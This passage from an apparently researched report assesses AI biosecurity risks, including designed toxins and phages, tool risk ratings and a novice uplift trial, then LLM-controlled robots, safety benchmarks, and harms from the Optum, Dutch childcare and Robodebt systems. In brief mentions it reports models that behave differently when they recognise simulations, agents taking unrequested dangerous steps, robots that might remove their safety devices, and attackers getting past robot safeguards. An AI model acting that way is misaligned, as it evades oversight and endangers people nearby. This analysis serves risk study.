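The 40,000 proposed molecules are unproven as weapons, so Sandbrink's word for them, "blueprints", is too strong. The program's prediction doesn't prove that a molecule is as toxic as predicted or that anyone could manufacture it. People who want to poison others can also use known poisons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article that retells the exercise, notes that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are sufficient.

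Experiments with genome models went further, because researchers built the designs and some of them worked. A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which work like language models but learn from DNA instead of words. The team used a small natural bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, as a template for designing new ones. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered the results in September 2025, before peer review, and the journal Science has since published them.

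The models generated thousands of genomes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the team built 302 of them, and 16 (5.3%) replicated and killed their bacterial hosts. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that the working viruses could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus used as a template. This is useful because doctors need new ways to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

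This result is limited in scope because bacteriophages don't infect people and the template's genome is tiny. The models could not reliably predict which designs would work, so people had to build and test hundreds. CAS, a scientific information service, points out that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and screen rises much faster than computing costs. A success rate of one in 19 for a very simple virus is therefore weak evidence of the rate for a complicated one.

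The team had also left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. In a commentary for Science, the public health researchers Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke praised this precaution but warned that further training might partly undo it, though they said it was unclear how easily. The experiment is still better evidence for Transformer's argument than the list of toxic molecules, because a model with no general competence helped to produce something that worked outside the computer.

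### How institutions rate the tools

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

Most of these models have little to do with weapons. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced tools for potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results. The assessors rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be examined case by case. The other 29 fell below both levels. The 13 Red tools are the 23% mentioned at the start of this report.

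| Finding | Share | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools rated Red | 23% | 13 of 57 |
| Advanced tools rated Amber | 26% | 15 of 57 |
| Red tools that are fully open | 61.5% | 8 of 13 |
| Tools in a wider survey with any safeguards | 3% | About 11 of 375 |

The last two figures come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also notes that technical safeguards for specialised tools generally lag behind those for general-purpose systems. The figures matter because anyone can download a fully open tool and run it privately, and its developer can't take it back. A company that offers a chatbot, by contrast, can refuse requests and close accounts.

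A Red rating is the assessors' judgement of what a tool could contribute, and they did not measure whether it helped anyone make a weapon. One ability that worried them was predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, which several Red tools can do. But *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, especially in cases unlike their training data.

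The ratings may also miss dangers because tools change quickly. A new version of the protein design program RFdiffusion came out in December 2025, after the assessment. Teran describes it as open-source and about ten times faster than the previous version. RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static and is building an observatory that will update its ratings continuously.

It is unclear which tools assessors should look at first. Computing power is a good guide to what a chatbot can do, and some reporting rules rely on it. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that nobody yet knows how well computing power predicts the abilities of biological tools. A small model with the right data might matter more than a large one.

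Frosst and Hooker (2024), of the AI company Cohere, reviewed the research and concluded that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. They considered many of the studies speculative or weak in their methods. Their conclusion needs updating because the working bacteriophages came later, but their criticism of the methods still applies to ratings that nobody has checked against laboratory results.

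### What happened when novices tried

Much of the early evidence on chatbots came from planning exercises on paper. In 2024 RAND found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models could already guide motivated people towards biological weapons. Neither conclusion shows how well an untrained person would do in a laboratory.

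*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were turned off.

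Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models had an effect. The models helped somewhat with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that a novice with a language model is about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely to complete one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core sequence, but so few people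 in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most novices into virologists in two months, but weak evidence that chatbots made no difference. Real attackers would also have to get materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. But they could work in a team, study at home and take longer than eight weeks, none of which the trial allowed.

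The reason for the failures matters for predicting what newer models will do. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests they needed to see the work done. This fits the usual explanation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, much as Lee says chip-making does. But the models also made mistakes, often recommending the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

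In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This weakens the reassurance from the trial, since developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can give novices manual skill. The analysis doesn't show how many novices would finish with a 2026 model, which would take another laboratory trial to measure.

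Some of the same organisation's scientists think people put too much faith in this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group grew cells without AI, which was much better than the researchers had expected. But growing cells is only one task, and over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core sequence.

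### What developers say about 2026 models

Developers' own tests in 2026 suggest that people with some training have more to gain than complete beginners. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Teran reports that both companies put their models in equivalent risk categories. The companies judged that the models could meaningfully help users with some technical background, but could not replace an expert in developing a new catastrophic weapon.

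Anthropic described the catastrophic biological risk that remained after its precautions as "very low but not negligible". SecureBio was uncertain how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would withstand attempts to get around them. The companies have a commercial interest in these judgements, but they also have access to the models without safeguards, which most outside researchers lack.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for work that might support biological weapons. According to *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, all the users were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic banned their accounts. Digi24's Romanian report *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, based on a Guardian article, says that one case involved planning experiments on a dangerous bird flu virus. Legitimate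 laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone don't prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

These users already had some expertise. Lentzos, one of the researchers behind the 2022 exercise, told The Guardian that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. Because a general chatbot also helps people who are already skilled, it can have the effect that Sandbrink associated with design tools.

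### From an intention to a release

A biological attack requires someone to want it, choose or design an agent, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it. A specialised model helps mainly with designing the agent.

| Step | What a specialised model can add | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing | People who want to cause mass harm |
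| Design | Many candidates, and predictions about them | Experts who set the objective and test the results |
| Materials | Very little | Money, equipment and suppliers |
| Laboratory skill | Possibly fewer failed attempts | Trained people, perhaps with advice from a general assistant |
| Production | Very little | Facilities, time and usually a team |
| Release | Possibly better predictions of the effects | People who plan it and carry it out |

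Sandbrink considers a terrorist attack with a designed pathogen unlikely, partly because few groups intend one. He adds that if chatbots make such an attack look easier, more groups may attempt it, and one of them may succeed.

Some attackers could skip the design step. The experts in Digi24's report expect people without scientific training to concentrate on existing pathogens and toxins. A design tool would matter more to a government or organisation that already has laboratories and staff.

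An invented example shows why. Suppose an expert team has a 10% chance of finding a design that works and a 50% chance of completing everything else, so its overall chance of success is 5%. A tool that raises the chance of finding a design to 50% would raise the team's overall chance to 25%. If a group of novices has the same chance of finding a design but only a 1% chance of completing everything else, the tool would raise its overall chance from 0.1% to 0.5%. Both overall chances become five times as high, but the experts gain 20 percentage points and the novices gain 0.4. The tool would add as much danger through novices as through experts only if about 50 times as many novice groups tried.

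Materials are a natural place to intervene, because every design has to become a physical substance. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against known dangerous sequences, but new designs may not resemble those sequences, so the checks have to keep improving. Equipment and materials also cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to the Australian experts in Lianhe Zaobao's report. That cost would stop many individuals but not a government.

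Producing enough of a weapons agent has been difficult even for governments. Sandbrink notes that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. A protein model doesn't help with coordination. A general system that could plan the work, divide it up and deal with problems might let a smaller group do it, leaving fewer traces.

Because the steps depend on each other, a precaution can help without making the AI model itself safe. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND plan with nine measures, including restricting dangerous information, making materials harder to get and detecting suspicious activity early. RAND also counts preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, since an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail.

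Transformer is right that narrow expertise is enough, in that the model needs no other ability, but a person with the model could not easily do the rest of the work. The evidence so far suggests that a specialised model is a more realistic concern in a capable laboratory than on a lone amateur's computer.

### When a general agent operates the tools

The division between chatbots and design tools worked well in 2023, when people usually had to prepare a design tool's inputs and interpret its results by hand. Software agents can now do some of this. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to use them. The researchers called for separate tests of whether agents can produce good designs.

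Developers are also deliberately connecting the two kinds of system. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved users. An add-on links it to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Teran reports that GPT-Rosalind beat an earlier OpenAI model on six of eleven tasks in a biology test, with the largest gains in choosing materials for assembling DNA. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial often gave wrong advice on a similar task.

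*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, concludes that combining the two could lower barriers for beginners and raise the worst harm that experts can do. It warns that assessors who test agents and tools separately may miss what they can do together, and that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be sufficient. The Forum also helped fund the trial of novices, which had a much less alarming result. The two findings are compatible because the trial gave people chatbots to consult and did not test agents that operate specialised tools.

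Physical work still limits what such a combination can do. In one project, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. But the experts Teran interviewed said that such laboratories can automate particular procedures and can't yet switch between tasks as a human researcher does. Teran expects systems that design, test and retrain in a continuous cycle in two to five years, which might remove much of the need for laboratory skill.

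A protein model is still narrow when an agent operates it, and purpose-built tools still outperform large general models on some biological tasks. The distinction between narrow and general systems therefore remains useful for describing each component. But it is a poor guide to the danger of the combined system, because the agent can supply the planning and general knowledge that the protein model lacks. A government that examined only specialised tools, or only chatbots, would overlook what someone could do with both together.

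Combining a general agent with a protein model also raises the question of loss of control, which a protein model alone doesn't. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. But it warns that an agent with a broad research goal, access to tools and weak supervision might take a dangerous step that nobody requested. The general agent would choose that step, and the narrow model would only make it more harmful.

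## Experiments with language models that control robots

The automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks could run GPT-5's experiments because engineers had set it up for particular procedures. Robot developers want machines without that limit, which could follow requests in ordinary language and work in rooms they have never entered. A common approach is to have a language model control the robot. The model may be no more capable than one in a chat window, but its mistakes can cause the robot to injure people.

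Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe robots controlled by language models as the overlap between classical robots, which have little autonomy or ability to reason, and software agents, which have more of both but no body. These robots can fail in the ways either one does, such as when a motor jams or the model misunderstands what someone wants. Perlo and colleagues admit that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term for an evolution of ordinary robotics.

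They sort the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and say that many are extensions of risks that software already poses. A body changes some of these risks more than others, because a robot can injure people directly and carry cameras and microphones from room to room. Bias that may lead a chatbot to insult someone might lead a peacekeeping robot to injure an innocent passer-by.

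### From a sentence to a movement

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 splits the work of controlling a robot between two models, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). A planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives the instruction, monitors the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model then turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. In one demonstration, the system directed a humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin.

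*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers give the planner the action model as a tool, alongside others such as web search. The planner is therefore a software agent, and one of its tools moves a machine.

The table follows the watering can through this process, with invented errors.

| Stage | What happens | Possible error | What could still prevent harm |
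|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Someone asks for the can to go in the green bin | The person has forgotten that the bin holds electrical cables | The planner, if it asks a question |
| Perception | Software identifies the can, the bin and any people | It misses a child beside the shelves | Another sensor |
| Plan | The planner lists the steps | The route crosses a wet floor | A separate safety check, or a person watching |
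| Motor command | The action model moves the joints | The arm swings too fast | Limits on force and speed, or an emergency stop |
| Result | The can moves | It hits someone | Nothing |

Until the robot acts on a motor command, an error is only data, and software can discard it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that once the robot moves, its motion can amplify a mistake before anything corrects it. They add that the same perception program can be harmless on its own and hazardous once it is connected to motors.

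Timing also matters more when a model controls a robot than when it writes text. Hansen and Xu tested whether the planner could identify important moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Nobody would notice a one-second delay in a text conversation, but a robot pouring 50 millilitres a second would spill 50 millilitres if it stopped one second late. The planner was worse at judging how far a task had progressed. It chose the correct level out of five for 57.4% of video frames, compared with 20% for random guessing.

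An older method called SayCan shows more exactly how a language model's output can select an action. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe how it works. The robot has a fixed list of actions, each with a short description. The language model estimates how well each description fits the instruction, and another program estimates whether the robot can complete that action from where it is. The robot picks the action with the highest product:

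score = P(description fits the instruction) × P(robot can complete the action)

If someone asks the robot to clean up a spill, "fetch the mop" might score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and "fetch the sponge" 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the robot fetches the sponge. Neither probability measures harm, so a dangerous action gets a low score only if the language model rates its description a poor fit for the request or the robot is unlikely to succeed at it.

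### Why a refusal may not stop the robot

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and for a chatbot, declining in words is enough. In a robot, the sentence "I can't help with that" stops the arm only if the software treats it as a command to stop. An action model outputs movements, so it may have no way to decline in words. SayCan uses the language model to score a list of actions rather than to write a reply. The robot performs the action with the highest score, so it always does something unless the list includes doing nothing.

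Feng and colleagues note that an instruction with no harmful language can lead to a hazardous movement, because text filters don't check whether the action is safe for that machine in that room. For example, "Pass me the knife" is an ordinary request from a cook but a dangerous one to obey if it comes from a toddler. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, in a 2026 call for research on safe physical AI, report that models have identified a risk in the abstract and then failed to act safely in a concrete situation, so a model that can explain why toddlers shouldn't have knives might still hand one over.

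Refusing halfway through a task can be dangerous too. A robot that stops while helping someone down the stairs could cause a fall, whereas a chatbot that stops mid-answer leaves an unfinished paragraph. The system therefore needs to be able to stop safely, as well as to recognize when it should stop.

Perlo and colleagues add that attackers can get past the safeguards of robots run by language models, much as they can with chatbots.

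### Asking chatbots to imagine a robot

Azeem and colleagues ran two sets of tests. In the first, they gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, sentences about a robot's job and measured the probability of different endings. One robot had to choose which of two people to ask for help. When one person was disabled and the other was not, GPT-3.5's probability of choosing the non-disabled person to carry a heavy box was on average 98 percentage points higher than its probability of choosing the disabled person. For cooking dinner, the gap was 67 points. The disabilities included deafness, which doesn't prevent a person from lifting a box. Mistral favoured the disabled person on the two tasks, by 33 and 35 points respectively, so a robot's buyer can't predict whom a particular model will favour just from knowing that language models are biased.

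These failures resemble the loan classifier's because the harm comes from a bad score, and the robot only acts on it. But Azeem and colleagues also tested scores that could affect someone's physical safety, such as the priority a rescue robot gives each person or the risk a security patrol assigns them. Mistral had at least a 70% probability of rating someone "high risk" when given no information except that the person was Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern.

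The second set of tests used four chatbots available in December 2023. The researchers told each one that it would control a robot that had arms, could talk to people and received accurate descriptions of its surroundings. Each chatbot then rated the tasks' acceptability and difficulty in a table. Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful, and four of those, such as picking out criminals by appearance, were also impossible to do properly.

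| Failure | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful tasks rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible tasks rated feasible, over two versions of the prompt | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was taking away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission. Many wheelchair users compare breaking their chair to breaking their legs. The chatbots rejected crimes more reliably when the instruction named the crime than when it described one. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

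Some task descriptions are ambiguous. In another task, the robot brings somebody a photo, says that everything will be safe if they put $200 in its hand, and then returns. This sounds like blackmail in an office, but Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a sale in an art gallery. A robot would need to know where it was and what the photo showed to tell the difference, and the chatbots were given only the sentence describing the task.

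The middle row of the table is harder to interpret than the top one, because a chatbot that rates stealing credit cards as "feasible" may be right. Azeem and colleagues count that rating as approval, since a robot might then attempt the task. Asking the chatbots about acceptability as well as difficulty reduced the share of all tasks they got wrong from about a fifth to an eighth.

Azeem and colleagues call a model unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would with a critical aircraft part. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to put a model in a robot, but it doesn't estimate how often the robot would do harm. The researchers ran each version of the prompt once per chatbot, and no robot acted on the responses. The chatbots are also nearly three years old, so the counts are a poor guide to current models.

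The researchers' recommendation remains more relevant than their scores. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), which announced the journal version of the work, reports their warning that language models should not be the only systems controlling a robot, especially in places such as factories and care homes. The warning would still apply if newer models gave better answers, because the rest of the robot would still have to carry those answers out.

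### From judging scenes to stopping a robot

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark also began as a test of judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the original version, in which a model receives an instruction and a description of the situation, sometimes with an image, and judges whether the instruction is desirable. Researchers compare its answers with people's and test whether they improve when the model has a "constitution", a written set of rules for robots similar to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, classes ASIMOV as a test of high-level decisions. A model could therefore do very well on it and still injure someone by dropping an object.

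The second version added video. According to its project page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, researchers used generative models to make realistic images and videos of scenes that change from safe to unsafe, and tested whether models could perceive the danger, reason about it and trigger an intervention. This is closer to what a robot has to do, since a safe instruction can become unsafe when somebody walks into the room.

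The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and tests the planner as an agent. Parada says it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. This partly closes the gap between words and movement, because the action model has no new command to carry out if the planner doesn't call it. But a movement already under way has to be stopped some other way.

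Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. These tests are more relevant to safety than a chatbot's opinion of a written task. But Google was testing its own product, and a robot that stops in a test may still fail to detect someone in a crowded kitchen.

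Other researchers are looking for warning signs inside the action model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a method called SAFE, which uses the model's internal activity to predict when a robot is about to fail at an unfamiliar task. The researchers measure how early the warning comes as well as how often it is right, because a warning is only useful if it comes before the failure.

### Household errands and a robot dog

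A robot's planner can be incompetent even when neither it nor its makers intend harm. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, examined this in 2025 with Butter-Bench, a benchmark that compares language models with people on household errands such as delivering butter. The robot was simple, so the errands tested planning and common sense more than dexterity. People did much better than the models of the time. This suggests that greater dexterity alone would not have made those models useful around the house, though a benchmark with one robot and a few errands can't show how they would do in other homes.

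In Anthropic's Project Fetch, also from 2025, two small teams of Anthropic staff with no robotics experience tried to program a robot dog, one with Claude's help and one without. The team with Claude got further and worked faster. Claude was helping people write software, not running the dog by itself, so the result is little evidence of how well it would control a robot. The result is more relevant to misuse, because it suggests that people may need less expertise to make a robot do what they want. But there was only one team on each side, so a single talented programmer could account for much of the difference.

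Newer planners can attempt longer tasks. Parada says that Gemini Robotics ER 2 handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a task takes 200 decisions and each has a 99% chance of being right, the robot completes the task without a mistake only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per decision, that rises to 82%. Real robots do better than this calculation suggests because they can notice a failed step and try again, but retrying can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping and breaking a glass.

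### Stopping and reversing mistakes

Alt and colleagues argue that hardware makes it harder to withdraw a faulty model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. Robots may be spread across warehouses, hospitals and people's homes, and someone might have to visit each one. Google's smallest Gemini Robotics model runs on the robot itself, which helps when the robot must react quickly or the internet is slow or unavailable, but the company can't always reach it. A permanent connection would solve this problem, though it would also give attackers a way in and send data from people's homes to a company.

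In another respect, robots are easier to stop than software. A robot is in one place, its battery runs down, and someone nearby may be able to press a button. None of this is true of Krakovna's self-copying program. Researchers have also begun to test whether a model that controls a robot allows shutdown.

Reversing a mistake is a separate problem from stopping one. Feng and colleagues treat recovery as its own part of robot safety because physical actions are typically irreversible. Software differs only in degree, since a file deleted without a backup can't be restored and money sent to a thief can't always be recovered. But engineers can often keep copies of data and test software changes in isolation before applying them, while they have no backup to restore if a robot injures someone's hand.

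Alt and colleagues raise several other questions that nobody has answered:

- **How to define safe behaviour.** There are too many things that could happen in a kitchen with a child in it for anyone to list them all. Existing standards mostly limit the force of collisions, so they don't cover a robot that gently hands over something dangerous.
- **How to test it.** Real trials are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical. Simulations are cheaper, but a model might learn to recognise them and behave differently.
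- **Whether a body makes a model more capable in general.** If models learn some mental skills faster by acting in the world, training robots could also improve their performance on tasks that have nothing to do with robots.
- **What happens if a robot can alter its own hardware.** It might be able to remove a physical safety device.

The last two are more speculative. Alt and colleagues say they would be less convinced that robot models need special safety methods if models acquired strong physical skills from text alone. They are launching an organisation, Convergent Robotics, to work on these problems, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary AI safety research won't solve them.

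Simulation also has an older weakness, the "reality gap", which Perlo and colleagues describe: a model that works in a simulated world fails in the real one because floors, lighting and objects differ. Researchers can narrow the gap by checking simulations against real trials. In one such check, researchers used a video model to predict how Gemini robot models would behave. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, though the trials covered only five tasks.

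### Dangerous errors and clumsy machines

This research indicates that ordinary model errors become dangerous when the model controls a robot. Misreading a sentence, missing a detail in a picture or losing track of a task is usually only annoying in a chatbot, but a robot that makes the same error might take someone's wheelchair or keep pouring hot coffee. The mechanism is well established, but none of these experiments measured how much a body increases the harm. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without a body and compare the harm.

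The other conclusion is that robots are too clumsy for the large-scale scenarios, so their incompetence is the more immediate danger. Parada acknowledges that Google's robots still need to become faster, more precise and more dexterous. Alt and colleagues report that models trained on large and varied collections of robot data still fail at unfamiliar tasks, though one recent model, π0.5, performed impressively in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. Robots at this level could not run a power station or replace the workers in a chip plant, tasks they would have to do in the forecasts of self-sufficient AI.

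Both conclusions can be true because they concern different harms. Clumsiness makes it hard for robots to take over anything, but a clumsy robot can still harm the person standing next to it. Clumsiness gives some protection against deliberate harm that takes skill, such as slipping poison into a drink, but a robot needs very little skill to push a wheelchair into a corner or block a fire exit.

The robots' clumsiness is also likely to diminish, and greater physical skill could increase the harm from poor judgement. As a hypothetical example, suppose that robots receive 1,000 harmful instructions, accept 10% of them and carry out 20% of those they accept, resulting in 20 harmful acts. If later models accept only 5% but carry out 80% of those, the number rises to 40, even though the models' judgement has improved. A falling rate of bad answers therefore wouldn't be enough to show that robots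 were getting safer.

Robots that share a model could also repeat one another's mistakes. Feng and colleagues describe fleets that receive updates from the same remote servers. A faulty update to such a fleet could cause the same accident in hundreds of buildings.

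## Harm on record from deployed classifiers, robots and vehicles

The scoring programs, factory robot arms and cars on record have seriously harmed people. All are much simpler than the machines in arguments about loss of control, and nothing in their design would lead them to resist being switched off. Decision software has already repeated the same mistake on a far larger scale than any robot fleet.

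### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so many organisations use a risk score to help choose who gets one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one widely used score using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

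The program used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the next year. It did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors are among the likely reasons. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

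To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The designers of the boat-racing program also chose a target that was easier to measure than what they wanted.

Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those among them with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Having a person approve each decision is weak protection when software selects which patients that person considers.

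The number of people harmed is unknown. Tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates cited in the study, and *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* puts the figure for this program alone at over 70 million. Most of those people were not harmed, because they would not have qualified under a fairer score either. The program was in use by 2013 and still in use nationwide in 2019.

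*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding came from one program at one medical centre. But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. In that analysis, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the program to predict a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

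New York regulators told Optum, the company behind the program, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, defended the product, the Star Tribune reported in 2019. There is no known compensation scheme for the patients who missed out, and few could have known they had anything to claim.

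### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents could claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. If the tax authority later decided they weren't entitled to it, they found out when the authority demanded the money back. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes the model as a black box, because staff received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

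One input to the Dutch tax authority's model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority ruled that this was discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

A high score led only to an inspection. The financial ruin came from the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which a parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the childcare bill could lose the allowance for the whole year. For instance, a hypothetical parent who received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

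The model didn't cause every case. The harsh recoveries began years before 2013, and investigators pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families in 2017. Journalists and members of parliament then spent years uncovering the rest.

A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government offered each victim at least €30,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many claims for additional losses were still unsettled. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, also blamed parliament and the courts.

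### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a much simpler method. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that the system compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income on their tax returns. It often assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly over the year. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the government sent a debt notice.

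An invented case shows how this went wrong. Somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the annual total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,525 in total, although the person would owe nothing.

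Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but benefits go largely to people without one. Justice Bernard Murphy pointed this out when he approved the first class action settlement, and said it should have been obvious to the government (The New Daily, *'Shameful chapter'*, 2021).

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The scheme pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Other counts are higher. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, and the first class action had 648,000 members. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that some people went without food to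 pay and that the royal commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

Many people noticed the problem early. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of income averaging and several oversight bodies held inquiries, but the Robodebt scheme continued until 2019. The government then stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and in 2020 it reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

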